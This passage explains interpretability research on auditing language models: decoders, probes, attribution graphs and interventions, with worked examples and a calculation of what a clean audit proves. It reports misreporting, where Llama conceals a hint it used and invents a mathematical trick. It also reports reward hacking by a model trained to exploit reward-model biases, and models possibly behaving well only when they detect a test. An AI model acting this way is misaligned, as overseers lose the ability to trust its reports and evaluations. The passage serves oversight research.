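One test checked whether the system could reveal something the model concealed. Llama could not give the 9,950th prime number or any of the next 49. The researchers then added the answer to the question as a "top-secret shortcut", and Llama answered correctly. When asked whether it had used a shortcut, it usually described a made-up mathematical trick. The decoder was much more likely to mention the hint.

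The decoder's description of the hint may not explain Llama's answer, because the decoder received only Llama's activity on the user's message, which contained the hint. It could have described the hint just as well if the hint had not affected the answer. The evidence that Llama used the hint comes from its behaviour, since it failed without the hint and succeeded with it. A better test of the decoder would include questions that Llama can answer unaided, and check whether the decoder describes a hint that made no difference.

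Huang and colleagues also tested whether the decoder could predict what Llama was about to do when given disguised harmful requests. On requests framed as part of a dream, the decoder with 16 concepts succeeded 50% of the time, compared with less than 30% for the other methods. But because the request was in the prompt, the decoder may have detected what the user asked for rather than what Llama was going to do.

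A third test had a more reliable correct answer because the researchers inserted one of 58 concepts into Llama's activity themselves. Llama read only the message "Hi," so the decoder could identify the concept only from the activity. The decoder named the concept much more often than Llama did when asked what it was thinking about. Inserted concepts can be stronger and cleaner than natural ones, so this shows only that the decoder can read a concept under good conditions.

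Restricting the decoder to a few concepts makes its answers easier to check, but can also make it miss more. The decoder revealed the hints best without the restriction, and removing it more than tripled the success rate on the most complicated type of disguised request.

#### Two explanations with different support

Huang and colleagues also used the system to investigate why Llama refused 50 harmful requests. The refusals typically expressed concern for the user's safety. When the researchers asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts included legal contexts and responsibility.

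The researchers treat the agreement as independent support because a separate procedure had produced the descriptions. But it only weakly supports the claim that fear of liability caused the refusals. The question had suggested that Llama might be protecting itself. The same description also mentions full stops, and a concept that responds to full stops could be active on almost any prompt, so the count of 48 needs a comparison with harmless requests. Harmful requests often involve crime, and a model can represent this without refusing because of it. Nobody has shown that suppressing the concept makes Llama comply or change its reasons, and Huang and colleagues say that such a claim is hard to test directly.

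Their other case is much stronger. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9. When the researchers asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts Llama was processing, about 30% of its answers mentioned times and dates, and date concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Reading the numbers as dates would fit this error, because 11 September comes after 9 September. In earlier work, Kevin Meng and others suppressed neurons related to dates, and Llama then gave the right answer.

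In both cases, a plausible concept was active before the answer and appeared in the decoder's output. Only the date explanation is also supported by an intervention, which corrected the error as the explanation predicts.

### Having a concept and acting on it

Finding the concept of deception in a model shows that the model can represent deception, but not that it intends to deceive anyone. People who worry about dishonest AI systems often suggest looking for this concept, but a long-standing objection is that a harmless system needs it too. Without it, a model couldn't warn a user about a fraudulent email or follow the plot of a crime novel.

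Besides detecting that a model has formed a concept, researchers can find out when the concept is active and what it affects. For example, a concept of deception is reassuring if it becomes active while the model reads a suspicious email, but worrying if it becomes active while the model reports on its own work and changes what the report says.

This reply improves on simply looking for the concept, but the email example shows that it is incomplete. In that example, the concept of deception is active before the model answers, and suppressing it might well stop the model from warning the user. The concept would then meet all four conditions for explaining the answer, even though the model is entirely honest. The researcher also needs to know whose deception the model represents, and whether the concept makes the answer more or less truthful.

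To show that a false statement was a lie, a researcher would have to find the correct answer in the model's state and show that something had overridden it. If the state held the wrong answer all along, the model was mistaken. Testing a probe under different conditions could help separate these cases. A probe for the model's own deception should respond when the model misleads someone, but not when it makes an honest mistake or describes another person's lie. A probe that responds in all three cases is detecting only the topic of falsehood.

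#### A concept that was always active

Lindsey and colleagues studied a model whose hidden goal they knew in advance. Its training had taught it to get high scores from reward models, systems that rate a model's answers during training, by exploiting their known biases. One of these was a supposed bias toward chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate".

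Features for the reward models' biases were active on this question, but they were also active in every other conversation whenever the model was speaking as an assistant, so their timing was not evidence about this answer in particular. Their constant activity was still evidence about the model, because a concept irrelevant to most conversations would not normally be active in all of them. The researchers suggest looking for such permanently active features when auditing a model.

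The effect of the bias features was harder to interpret. In the attribution graph, they contributed quite weakly to "chocolate". Features for recipes in general, including some related to herbs, contributed more, and did so directly. The model had apparently learned during training to mention chocolate alongside the broader goal. Yet when the researchers pushed the bias features in the negative direction, the answer changed to "vegetables".

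Both results can be true. In the Dallas example with invented scores, the answer scored 5 and the next-best word scored 4, so a contribution of 2 points was enough to decide the answer. The hidden goal could likewise have decided the answer if the scores were close, while most of the support for "chocolate" came from habit. The negative push may also have had a larger effect than removing the features would. So the goal influenced the answer, but "it said chocolate because it wanted to please the reward model" overstates what the graph shows.

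Tracing every feature this way would take too long, so researchers would benefit from a quick way to estimate which ones matter. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a preliminary finding that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it will change the model's behaviour. Researchers could use these connections to choose which features to test first.

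#### A model that represents being tested

The distinction between having a concept and acting on it is useful in safety tests. A probe for "this is a test" would detect that a model represents being tested, but it would not show whether the model behaves well for that reason or would behave the same way anywhere else.

An intervention can help show whether a model behaves well because it has noticed that it is being tested. The researcher weakens the model's representation of being tested, leaves the prompt unchanged, and compares the model's behaviour before and after the edit. If the model behaves worse after the edit, its good behaviour may have depended on noticing the test. As with any deletion, the researcher needs to edit random directions as a control and allow for the possibility that the model holds a second copy of the information.

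Anthropic has used this approach on a Claude Sonnet model. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites that work as a case where adding or subtracting a direction was more effective than complex methods. The case helped to persuade the interpretability team that Nanda leads at Google DeepMind to stop pursuing complete explanations of networks and to work on problems where it can measure success. The simple method suits this question because researchers can find out whether recognising a test affects what the model does without fully explaining how the model recognises it.

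#### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no worrying concept is much harder to interpret than one that does. Lindsey and colleagues say there is a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss a computation that matters for safety, so finding nothing should reduce suspicion only modestly.

A calculation shows how modestly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that an audit would find such a goal a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the probability is:

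0.10 × 0.75 / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.077

The risk falls from 10% to about 7.7%. If the audit found 95% of hidden goals, it would fall to about 0.6%. The value of a clean result depends almost entirely on the detection rate, which is largely unknown for real systems. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. Researchers can estimate the rate by hiding known goals in models and having other teams search for them, but a goal that a model acquired by accident may be harder to find than one planted deliberately.
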